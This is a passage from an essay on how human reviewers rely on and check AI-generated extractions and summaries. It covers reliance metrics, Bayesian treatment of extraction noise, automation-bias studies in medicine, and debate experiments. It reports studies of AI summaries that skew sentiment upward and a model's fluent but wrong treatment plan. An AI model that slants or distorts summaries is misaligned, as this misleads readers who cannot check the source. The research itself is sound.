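If a reviewer first counts 40 deaths in a trial report, sees 60 in the extraction and settles on 55, the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A value of 0 means that the reviewer ignored the extraction, and 1 means that they adopted it. (Raees and Papangelis invert this fraction in their appendix.) The measure doesn't depend on whether the extraction was right, so a high value may be good or bad.

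Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that do take this into account:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where their first judgement was wrong and the advice was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where their first judgement was right and the advice was wrong.

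Both measures require the person to make a first judgement before seeing the advice. They also leave out every case in which that judgement agrees with the advice, because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can tell then whether the person relied on the advice.

The two ratios only make sense together. In the hotel experiment, participants who saw the program's verdict without an explanation had a relative self-reliance of 71.9%, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same participants had a relative AI reliance of only 29.6%. When they disagreed with the program, they switched to its answer 28.1% of the time if it was wrong and 29.6% of the time if it was right. They mostly kept their first answer and hardly distinguished good advice from bad.

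The ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance. One would expect this if people followed the advice more often, whether or not it was right.

Published rates of "over-reliance" are hard to compare because researchers define the term differently. According to Raees and Papangelis, about ten of their 22 experiments used an older definition, which counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person's first judgement was just as wrong. That definition produces higher rates than the one used here.

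Experiments need to observe how much people rely on a system, because self-reports are an imprecise measure of reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between participants' self-reported reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendation was 0.425, so the self-reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

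### What distorts the results

Many experiments show people far more errors than they would meet at work. The program in the hotel experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. In another trial that Sánchez describes, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six cases given to one group of physicians. An experiment needs enough errors to measure the catch rate, but raising the error rate can reverse the apparent effect of the advice.

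In the hotel experiment's group without explanations, accuracy was 55.5% before people saw the verdicts and 53.9% afterwards, so the advice seems slightly harmful. To estimate accuracy at the program's normal error share of 14%, we assume that people start out right 55.5% of the time whether the program is right or wrong, and that they never abandon an answer it confirms. Then *k* is 0.555 + 0.445 × 0.296, or about 69%, and *c* is 0.555 × 0.719, or about 40%. With half the verdicts wrong, the accuracy formula gives 54.3%, close to the observed figure. With 14% wrong, it gives about 65%, so the same people responding in the same way would have gained about nine points from the advice.

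The share of errors in a test can also change which reviewer looks better. If A and B kept the same rates, A would score higher in a test with 30% errors (82% to 72%), but B would score higher in one with 2% errors (97% to 93%). In practice, their rates would probably change too, because people tend to search less carefully when errors are rare.

Instructions also affect how many errors participants catch. Irons and colleagues told participants that an AI system had produced the answers and asked them to judge whether each one was correct. At work, checking is usually only part of a larger task, such as completing a systematic review or a day's cases. The researchers also discarded articles for which participants had barely opened the supporting material or had taken less than 30 seconds. This is a sensible way to exclude people who aren't trying, but it also excludes those who trust the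 software so much that they don't check it. The resulting catch rates describe people who were looking for errors and had the evidence open, and are probably higher than the rates in ordinary work.

Experimenters can also make people more trusting. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists first read ten mammograms for which the system's suggestions were all correct. This was meant to establish the system's credibility before they saw any wrong suggestions. People come to trust real software in a similar way, but over a longer time and with some errors.

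Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or online crowd workers. It's unclear which way this biases the results. An expert may recognise an implausible value at once and has a professional reason to care about it. But an expert also has a backlog and perhaps months of good experience with the tool, which could make them less likely to check its output. Irons and colleagues suggest that professional data curators might be less inclined than their participants to accept a model's explanations. This is plausible but untested. Jain and colleagues found that a form of assistance that helped people at first stopped helping as they got better at checking facts, so the result of a single session may not last.

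Most participants also see very few errors. With 15 answers and an error share of 30%, a person in the experiment by Irons and colleagues saw four or five wrong answers on average, and each one changed their catch rate by more than 20 points. Averaging over the 54 people in a group helps, but their wrong answers all came from the same small set, so one or two obvious ones could raise the whole group's rate. The formula for sensitivity also gives an infinite score to anyone who catches every error, so researchers have to adjust the counts. Even reviewer A's catch rate of 54%, based on 100 errors, has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

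Finally, the answer key may be disputable. Participants in the study by Jain and colleagues could label a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", but the scoring had only two categories, and both labels counted as "inaccurate". "Can't confidently assess" always counted as a wrong answer, even if the evidence was unclear.

Mistakes in the answer key distort results most when extraction errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items are wrong, and the key lists those 20 plus another 20 that are actually right. A perfect reviewer would reject only the 20 real errors. Measured against this key, the reviewer would have an overall accuracy of 98% but a catch rate of only 50%.

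## Judging a claim from the extraction alone

A reviewer who never sees the source can't check whether the extraction is faithful to it. They may reject an extraction that sounds absurd, but they can't tell a plausible error from a plausible fact. They can still be less confident in their conclusion the more often the software makes mistakes. Probability theory gives the right amount of doubt, which is a useful standard to compare people's actual judgements with.

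### What noise should do to belief

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a study then tests it. If the claim is true, the study reports a supporting finding with probability 0.9. If the claim is false, it does so with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the probability that the claim is true once the study has reported support:

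P(true, given support) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Someone who reads the study itself and sees that it supports the claim should be 90% confident that the claim is true. This figure is the chance that the claim is true and the study supports it, divided by the total chance that the study supports it, whether the claim is true or false.

Now suppose the reviewer sees only an extraction, and the software flips the finding at random with probability *e*, turning support into no support or the reverse. An extraction can then show support either because the study found it and the software copied it correctly, or because the study didn't find it and the software got it wrong:

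P(extraction shows support, if the claim is true) = 0.9(1 − *e*) + 0.1*e*

P(extraction shows support, if the claim is false) = 0.1(1 − *e*) + 0.9*e*

With an error share of 10%, the two probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, and Bayes' rule gives a belief of 82%. With an error share of 30%, they are 0.66 and 0.34, and the belief should be 66%. At 50%, the extraction gives no information about the claim, so the reviewer should stay at even odds.

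A reviewer who ignores the noise keeps using 0.9 and 0.1, and so stays 90% confident however bad the software is. With an error share of 30%, this reviewer would expect to judge 90 out of 100 such claims correctly but would get 66 right.

When a claim starts at even odds, this overconfidence doesn't change a yes-or-no verdict, because 66% and 90% both favour the claim. It matters more when the claim was already doubtful. If only one such claim in five is true, a supporting finding read in the original justifies 69% confidence in the claim. The same finding read in an extraction justifies 53% if the error share is 10%, and only 33% if it is 30%. With a 30% error share, a reviewer who forgets about extraction errors accepts a claim that is probably false.

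The gap also widens as evidence accumulates. If a reviewer starts at even odds and extractions from three independent studies all show support, ignoring the noise raises the reviewer's confidence in the claim to 99.9%. With 30% noise, it should be 88%.

These calculations assume the reviewer knows the error share. In practice the reviewer would have to guess it, but any reasonable guess gives a better answer than assuming it is zero.

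### Errors that push in one direction

Random flips are a fairly mild problem because they tend to cancel out. If software is wrong 10% of the time and extracts the same finding three times with independent errors, the majority result is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

The same is true across studies. If 10% of studies support a false claim by chance, extraction errors that randomly flip 30% of the results raise the share of supporting extractions to 34%. Most extractions still correctly count against the claim, and the majority is more likely to be right as more studies are added.

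Suppose instead that the software's only error is to turn half of all unfavourable findings into favourable ones. Then 55% of the extractions support the false claim (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), so adding more studies makes the reviewer surer of the wrong answer. Yet over an equal mix of true and false claims, this software gets only 25% of findings wrong, compared with 30% for software that errs at random.

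Directional errors aren't always worse than random ones. If a claim is equally likely to be true or false and 10% of findings are extracted wrongly, a reviewer who goes along with a single extracted finding is right 82% of the time, whether the errors are random or all favour the claim. Directional errors do more harm when the reviewer adds up several extractions. A reviewer who knew the size of the bias could correct for it, since in the example above 95% of extractions would support a true claim and 55% a false one. But the reviewer can't tell the size of the bias from the extractions alone.

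Selective omission and overgeneralisation both skew a claim in one direction. Ignoring the image generator Emu3's poor benchmark score made a report's conclusion look stronger than it was, and the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied tended to broaden conclusions. A missing standard deviation, by contrast, usually makes a claim look neither stronger nor weaker. If a summary drops a caveat, a second summary by the same model will probably drop it too, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

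Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, looked for this kind of slant in summaries already in use. They collected TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 American hotels, along with 96,630 customer reviews, and used VADER to score the sentiment of each text from −1 to +1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was larger for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where travellers most need accurate information.

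Part of the gap may come from the scoring. VADER adds up the positive and negative words in a text and scales the total to a fixed range, so a long, mostly favourable paragraph tends to score near the top even if it mentions the common complaints. An average over separate reviews is lower because the negative reviews pull it down. If 85 of 100 reviews scored 0.95 and the other 15 scored −0.65, their average would be 0.71, but a fair summary of them might well score above 0.9. This effect should be strongest for hotels with mixed reviews, and the gap did peak at around 2.5 to 3 stars. The lean may be real, but a comparison with human-written summaries of the same reviews would be better evidence.

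### Product reviews and their summaries

Quan and Shen didn't test whether travellers were misled. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers were misled by real machine-made summaries of product reviews. On average across the models tested, 26.42% of summaries changed the sentiment of the original text, for instance by making a neutral text sound positive.

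For the human experiment, the team picked summaries in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. UC San Diego's account of the work, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, reports that 70 people took part and that the products included headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants who read the original review chose to buy the product 52.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% for those who read the summary, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*.

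The paper's abstract describes this as people being 32% more likely to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the summaries raised purchases by 60%. They had a much smaller effect on price. In their reply to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues report that people would pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading the distorted summary.

This is good evidence that people who see only a distorted extraction tend to accept it. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of AI summaries in general, because the experimenters selected the distortion. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that only about 4% of the summaries of Amazon reviews turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. If each of these raised the chance of a purchase by 31 percentage points, the average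 effect over all summaries would be a little over one point. Changes in the other direction would offset some of that.

GPT-3.5-turbo made 7.9% of reviews sound more positive and 8.1% sound more negative. The most common change, for all four models in that version, was from positive to neutral. So the errors here seemed to push reviews towards neutral rather than consistently in one direction, which would make good and bad products harder to tell apart.

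Some of the measured changes in sentiment may be labelling errors. The team used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to label the sentiment of each review and each summary. In a test on 500 reviews, its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If each label had an independent 8% chance of being wrong, about 15% of review-summary pairs would contain at least one wrong label. Three of the four models had change rates of between 14.5% and 16% on Amazon reviews. The 15% estimate is probably too high, because a model that misreads a lukewarm review may misread its summary the same way, but labelling errors still make the exact change rates doubtful.

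A change of sentiment also isn't always clearly a fault. In one review, a customer called a Samsung tablet fun and useful for the price, then complained about its storage and battery, and said they had returned it. The classifier rated the review neutral. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept the complaints and the return but little of the praise, and the classifier rated it negative. For someone deciding whether to buy the tablet, the summary arguably gets the main point across. A peer reviewer of the paper similarly objected that choosing what to emphasise is a normal part of summarising. The team replied that a summary of a review should preserve the customer's own judgement. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what the customer's judgement was in a mixed review like this one.

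The human experiment also had no group that read a faithful summary; participants read either the original or a distorted summary. People might buy more headphones after reading a short, tidy text than a rambling one, even if both are equally favourable, so the 31 points may include an effect of summarising itself. The statistical test also slightly overstates the certainty of the result because it treats all decisions as independent, although the reported chi-squared value of 78 implies roughly 700 decisions, or about ten per person. An effect this large would very likely survive a stricter test, but the estimate of its size would be less certain.

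(Journalists' summaries contain errors too. Live Science reports that the chatbots hallucinated 60% of the time when people asked about the products. In the paper, that figure comes from a separate test in which models had to say whether news stories from after their training were true. Someone who read only the article could not have known this.)

### Wrong labels on headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true, then showed its answers to people. This task only resembles extraction, because ChatGPT had no source document and gave a verdict on the claim itself. As with a bare extraction, nothing on the screen helped readers check the answer.

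ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. But it identified only three of the 20 true headlines, called four false, and was unsure about 13.

The experiment had 2,159 American participants. About half of them said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. The remaining participants either saw ChatGPT's answer below each headline or could click to see it.

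People who had to see ChatGPT's answers were 12.75 percentage points less likely than the control group to believe the four true headlines it mislabelled, and 9.12 points more likely to believe the two false headlines for which ChatGPT's answers were uncertain. Both changes are harmful, and they are the only significant changes in belief that DeVerna and colleagues report for this group. Overall discernment, the gap between belief in true headlines and belief in false ones, was 4.5 points lower with the answers, but this difference could be due to chance.

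The fall of 12.75 points doesn't show that participants reasoned badly. ChatGPT called 22 headlines false and was right about 18. Someone who knew that record and began from even odds should have been 82% confident that a headline was false once ChatGPT called it false. They would have had good reason to doubt the four true headlines too. The rise in belief after an "unsure" answer also makes some sense, because 13 of the 15 headlines that got this answer were true. With only 40 headlines, these proportions are rough, and participants had no way of knowing them.

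The more puzzling result is that correct labels did so little good. One clue comes from a further group, which saw fact checks written by a person and had 18 points better discernment than the control group. Belief in false headlines hardly changed in that group either. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater belief in true headlines, and the human fact checks confirmed those clearly, whereas ChatGPT confirmed only three. The advantage may therefore owe more to the content of the checks than to their human author. (The researchers also recruited this group a year later, so chance didn't decide who ended up in it.)

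Letting people choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers didn't help. Participants who opened the answers were 29 points more likely to believe the false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly identified as false than those who left the answers closed. The answers may not have caused this difference, since people may have clicked mostly on headlines they already believed and then disregarded what they read.

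### Quotations chosen by opposing sides

An accurate quotation can still mislead, as the debt company's alleged payment date did. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, studied how people judge from quotations when someone has an interest in misleading them. Hired writers, not software, chose the quotations. They read stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction, and each writer argued for one of two answers to a question about the story, with up to three short quotations as support. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, whether or not it was right.

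The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question. They could open the story but had no time to read it through. They were most accurate when they also saw both sides' quotations and least accurate with the story alone. Adding the writers' arguments to the quotations didn't improve accuracy. A quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments, but this was unrelated to how well they did.

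The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), used 16 judges who had done well in a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes. With only quotations from both sides, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.1% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. With arguments as well, they got 72.8% right and 20.4% wrong, which isn't a significant difference. Adding a round of counter-arguments changed almost nothing. When the researchers raised the penalty for guessing, judges abstained far more often. The share of wrong answers fell to about 13% with or without arguments, but the share of correct answers also fell, by about 12 percentage points.

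One question in the follow-up was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaced the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same passage, in which the ship's machine pleads with a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. The passage is genuine and fits either answer. The evidence against the wrong answer is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which no quotation can show.

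Writers chose half of the quotations in these experiments to support a wrong answer, but the quotations still helped the judges. This is probably because each judge saw quotations for both answers and could see what each selection had left out. A summary or a single highlighted passage gives the reviewer only one selection. Parrish and colleagues never showed judges the quotations for only one answer, so we can't tell from their results how much harm a one-sided extraction does. The results do suggest that it would be better to ask software for the best evidence on each side than for one summary, provided that it can find good evidence for both.

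### When many papers or readers depend on the same AI

A reviewer who gets three supporting extractions can treat them as three pieces of evidence only if their errors are independent. If all three come from one study and one run of the software, they count as one piece of evidence. With 30% noise, the reviewer should then be 66% confident in the claim, the same as after a single extraction. Three independent extractions would justify 88%.

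In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) uses an economic model, without data, to work out what happens when this problem affects a whole literature. The model starts from the observation that AI has made papers much easier to write, while checking them still takes time. Readers can verify a shrinking share of what appears, so they ask an AI to summarise the literature instead.

In the model, many papers address a question with two possible answers. A share *s* of the papers repeat one AI's answer. The others are carefully researched, and each is right with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The summary reports whichever answer most papers give.

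If the AI's answer is right, so is the majority. If the AI is wrong, only careful papers can be right, and they make up a fraction (1 − *s*)*q* of the literature. They outvote the error as long as this exceeds one half:

(1 − *s*)*q* > 1/2, which is the same as *s* < 1 − 1/(2*q*)

If careful papers are right 80% of the time, correct papers lose their majority once more than 37.5% of all papers copy a wrong answer. Suppose 300 of 1,000 papers copy a wrong answer. Of the 700 careful papers, 560 are right, so correct papers outnumber incorrect ones by 560 to 440. If 400 papers copy the wrong answer, incorrect papers outnumber correct ones by 520 to 480. On harder questions, where careful papers are right only 60% of the time, the threshold falls to about 17%.

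A summary of a large literature is almost certain to be right below the threshold, but above it, the summary is right only if the AI was. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, crossing the threshold raises the error rate from close to zero to 10%. Readers can't discover the mistake by comparing answers, because everyone who asks gets the same wrong one.

The summary in this model would pass any faithfulness check, because the errors are in the papers it summarises. A summariser that also favoured the AI's own answer would go wrong with a smaller share of copied papers.

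Kuhle calculates that the threshold doubles to 75% of the literature (still with *q* at 80%) if authors who use AI adopt its answer only half the time and otherwise work independently. AI peer review lowers the threshold. If an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with it but only half of those that disagree, the threshold drops to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter of the dissenting papers, the summary repeats the AI's answer even when no author has used AI. Kuhle proposes basing summaries on preprints, which haven't been through review, but that only restores the original threshold of 37.5%.

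Nobody knows how close any real field is to such a threshold. Counting papers is also a crude way to summarise them, and a competent systematic review would give one large trial more weight than a hundred short papers that repeat each other. But careful papers share data and methods, so their errors aren't fully independent either. Repetition can look like corroboration, and this matters more than the exact percentages.

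The same reasoning applies to reviewers. If two people each read a file and independently misjudge 10% of such files, both will be wrong about 1% of them. If both rely on one extraction that is wrong 10% of the time, and neither can check it, they will both be wrong on up to 10%, and the second review adds almost nothing. Giving the second reviewer a different model's extraction should help, but perhaps less than hoped. Kuhle cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard. With three equally likely wrong options, they would match by chance only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

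## Why reviewers miss errors they could check

Reviewers who have the source in front of them still miss errors. Students in Skitka's flight simulator study followed wrong instructions while the correct reading was on the same screen. Doctors who edit a language model's writing make similar mistakes.

Many American doctors now answer patients' online messages by editing a reply that a model has drafted. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors do this. Twenty primary care physicians each reviewed 18 drafts and could change them before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors. One misspelt a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication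 of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed the errors in about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts on average. At least 13 physicians missed each error, 15 missed the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least four others edited each draft but left the mistake in.

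That is a catch rate of about 33% with an error share of 22%. The catch rate doesn't measure over-reliance, because no physicians wrote replies without a draft. The study also can't separate the possible causes, and the evidence on those comes mostly from other experiments.

### The first answer seen

The reviewer sees the extracted answer before looking at the evidence. That answer can become an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little.

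*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how strongly automated suggestions can influence reviewers. As described earlier, its radiologists graded mammograms while seeing a simulated AI's suggestion. The full results also include a moderately experienced group.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right (*k*) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (*c*) |
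|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost identically. A hospital that assessed its radiologists only on such cases would not discover that some of them were far easier to mislead than others.

The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers didn't compare these results with readings done without AI. The 37-point gap for the very experienced group therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If those radiologists would have graded 65% of the images correctly on their own, right suggestions would have added about 17 points and wrong ones would have taken away about 20.

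A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include that comparison. Nine readers each assessed 20 scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers gave these harmless cases the lowest suspicion rating 63.3% of the time without the annotations and 23.3% of the time with them. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones, though each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

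A suggestion from a good system is evidence, so moving towards it isn't necessarily a mistake. A better sign of anchoring is that people's reliance on a suggestion depends on when they see it. In the earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite, people relied less on wrong advice if they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. If they had treated the advice purely as evidence, the order should have made no difference.

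A suggestion can also change where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the British screening readers who found fewer cancers when the software had missed them also looked at those cancers less often and for less time.

### Checking takes time and usually finds nothing

Suppose a check takes time *t*, the extraction is wrong with probability *e*, and a check exposes an existing error with probability *d*. If an error that gets through costs the reviewer *L*, measured in the same units as *t*, then checking is worth the reviewer's time only when

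*e* × *d* × *L* > *t*

If 2% of extractions are wrong, a 30-second check that exposes 80% of errors is worthwhile for the reviewer only if a missed error would lose them more than about 31 minutes. If 20% are wrong, the figure is about three minutes. This calculation counts only the harm to the reviewer, which may be much smaller than the harm to a patient or a debtor, so skipping the check can be sensible for the reviewer but bad for everyone else.

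*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on limiting how much material human reviewers receive, cites research from patent offices that provides some evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time. When promotion reduced the hours examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

Invented references are a good test of this explanation because a reviewer can expose one by searching for its title, yet some still pass peer review. Naito reports an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, contained at least two references that were probably invented. The database of more than 2,200 legal incidents mentioned earlier contains similar failures, and many of the invented cases presumably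 reached a court because whoever filed the document hadn't looked them up.

Peer reviewers may skip checking references because the checks would rarely find anything. Suppose that each affected paper has 50 references, two of them invented, and that a reviewer looks up five at random. The chance of picking at least one invented reference is 19%. But only one paper in twenty is affected, so a reviewer who did this for every paper would find an invented reference in about 1% of them. In the other 99%, the reviewer would only confirm that those five references exist.

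Finding an error also creates work. Dartmouth researchers who studied 146,000 patient-doctor conversations warn that correcting a poor draft can take longer than writing a reply. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, says colleagues estimate that drafts save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks a doctor who has to change three-quarters of a draft may lose time overall. The team has not yet measured how long doctors spend editing, so these are informed guesses. If they are right, a busy doctor has a reason not to look too hard for faults.

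### When errors are rare

Naito also cites research showing that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a larger share of them. Signal-detection theory shows that catch rates can fall even without the obvious cause, drifting attention.

Take a reviewer who can tell right items from wrong ones as well as reviewer A in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 1.7. This reviewer wants as many correct judgements as possible and minds both kinds of mistake equally. The best response bias is then

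response bias = ln[(1 − *e*)/*e*] / sensitivity

where ln is the natural logarithm. If half of the items are wrong, the best bias is zero and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. If 10% are wrong, the best bias is about 1.3 and the catch rate is 33%. If 2% are wrong, the catch rate is under 8%. The reviewer examines every item equally well in all three cases. When errors are rare, though, an item that looks odd is more likely to be a right one that happens to look odd, so rejecting it usually causes a mistake.

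This changes if missing an error is worse than rejecting a correct item. If it is nine times as bad, a reviewer who faces 10% errors should return to a neutral threshold, which catches 80% of the errors but also rejects 20% of the correct items. Low catch rates for rare errors may therefore mean that the reviewer is inattentive or has too little incentive to be suspicious.

Reviewers who miss errors also underestimate how common errors are. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, the average physician caught about 1.3 of the four errors, and so saw errors in about 7% of drafts when the true figure was 22%. If 2% of items contain errors, even a reviewer who catches every error has a 55% chance of finding none in the first 30 items, and one who catches half of them has a 74% chance.

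Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This may be true, but they didn't vary the number of errors, and errors in 22% of drafts are not rare. A proper test would give similar reviewers different shares of errors and compare their sensitivity as well as their catch rates. If only their threshold for flagging an error changed, reviewers would be responding to how common errors were, whereas a fall in sensitivity would mean that they were examining the items less well.

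### A choice or a lapse?

If people skip checks because checking is rarely worth the effort, they should check more when checking becomes easier or the reward rises. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. Some also saw the AI's route, drawn on the maze or written as a list of directions. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could see the mistake.

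When no route was shown, people accepted wrong suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. A drawn route made no clear difference in small or medium-sized mazes, but it reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, which take the most effort to solve unaided. Written directions, which are tedious to follow, didn't help. Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion when the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, but only 15 people saw that version.

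Raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per correct maze also led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions, but the effect was less than half that of drawing the route (0.93 against 2.47 on the scale of the statistical models). In the last experiment, people were willing to give up more pay for the AI's help when the maze was harder or when the route was drawn instead of written.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice. They contrast this with the view that it is a built-in bias, in which people take a mental shortcut or stay anchored to the machine's answer without weighing anything. On that view, a missed error is a lapse, and the reviewer may well believe they have checked.

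The maze results suggest that people choose not to check, but they don't rule out lapses of attention. A larger bonus could make people more alert as well as more willing to do the work, and a line that turns blue can catch the eye of someone who wasn't checking. The researchers also used the older, broader definition of over-reliance, so some of the increase in harder mazes may come from people who would have chosen the wrong exit anyway. Participants lost at most 50 cents for choosing a wrong exit, so it's unclear how the findings apply to checking a medical record.

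An experiment could test whether reviewers choose not to check or miss errors through a lapse by recording whether each reviewer opened the passage that contradicts the extraction. The experimenters would vary how long the passage takes to open and the penalty for missing an error, and tell reviewers what share of the extractions are wrong. If not checking is a choice, nearly all the missed errors should be in items whose source the reviewer never opened, and reviewers should open more sources as the penalty rises. If it's a lapse, some reviewers will read the contradicting sentence and approve the extraction anyway, even when the penalty is high. The experimenters could also ask reviewers how confident they are, because someone who chose to skip a check should know that they skipped it.

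The evidence is mixed. In Skitka's experiment, checking took only a glance, so failing to check looks like a lapse, although even a glance takes some effort when several gauges need watching. The eye-tracking results are hard to explain as a choice, because radiologists can't decide to ignore a tumour they haven't noticed. They may, however, have decided to stop searching early because the software had raised no alarm. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy, so knowing that the software makes mistakes isn't enough protection.

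Both processes probably occur, perhaps in the same person on the same day. The remedy depends on which one dominates. An easier check helps someone who is saving effort, but someone who has read the right sentence without taking it in may need to write down their own answer first. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that forced people to think reduced their reliance on both wrong and right advice.

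### Does good prose hide mistakes?

According to research that Naito cites, people tend to judge a text true if it is easy to read. Language models write readable text whether or not the content is right. For example, Schwartz and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a model from the early days of ChatGPT, how to treat a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain. It produced a detailed, orderly plan that included starting HIV drugs within two weeks of the antifungal treatment, although a randomised trial had found that starting early raises the death rate. A specialist should notice this error, but nothing in the plan's style would alert other readers to it.

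The physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues also liked the drafts. Of the 20, 19 found them helpful, 18 trusted the AI's performance and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. They had missed most of the errors, so the drafts were good as far as they could tell, and their approval doesn't show that the style persuaded them.

However, Naito cites experiments in which labelling a text as AI-generated made people think it less accurate, whether or not the text was true. Reviewers of extractions usually know that a machine wrote them, so this suspicion could offset some of the effect of fluent writing. An experimenter could test this by putting the same error into a polished summary and a clumsy one. Fluency explains missed errors in summaries better than missed errors in tables, because a table entry such as a date has no prose style.

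### Omissions with the source open

There is only weak evidence that people miss more omissions than false statements, though one would expect them to, because an omission leaves nothing on the screen to compare with the source.

Experiments that seed errors into summaries of patient records are hard to find, but *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how clinicians handle naturally occurring errors in model-written medical summaries. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians working without special assistance found 50.4% of the omissions. That is a poor result for medically important information, but better than the one-third of errors that physicians caught in the messaging study.

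Software that checks other software has particular trouble detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave language models transcripts of medical consultations and two versions of the notes, one intact and one with a single planted error. They measured how often the models scored the faulty version below the intact one, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight setups, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

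Fox and colleagues think this weakness is specific to machines rather than common to all reviewers. They point out that the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as factual errors. That comparison rests on four drafts, so it is weak evidence. The task also made omissions unusually easy to notice, because a patient's message is short and a doctor who has just read it already has some idea of what the reply should contain. In a real example from the Dartmouth study, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote in about constant nausea, and the AI's draft suggested changes to her diet. Her doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Someone reading a summary of a 300-page record has much less idea of what the summary should contain.

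People also disagree about what counts as an omission. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that searches hospital records for information missing from a model's summary. Two clinicians independently reviewed 250 of its suggestions. At least one judged 141 to be meaningful omissions, but both did for only 71. So when a reviewer leaves a gap in a summary, they may have missed it, or seen it and thought it didn't matter. The measured catch rate for omissions depends heavily on who decides which gaps count.

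### Expertise, and how far these findings carry over

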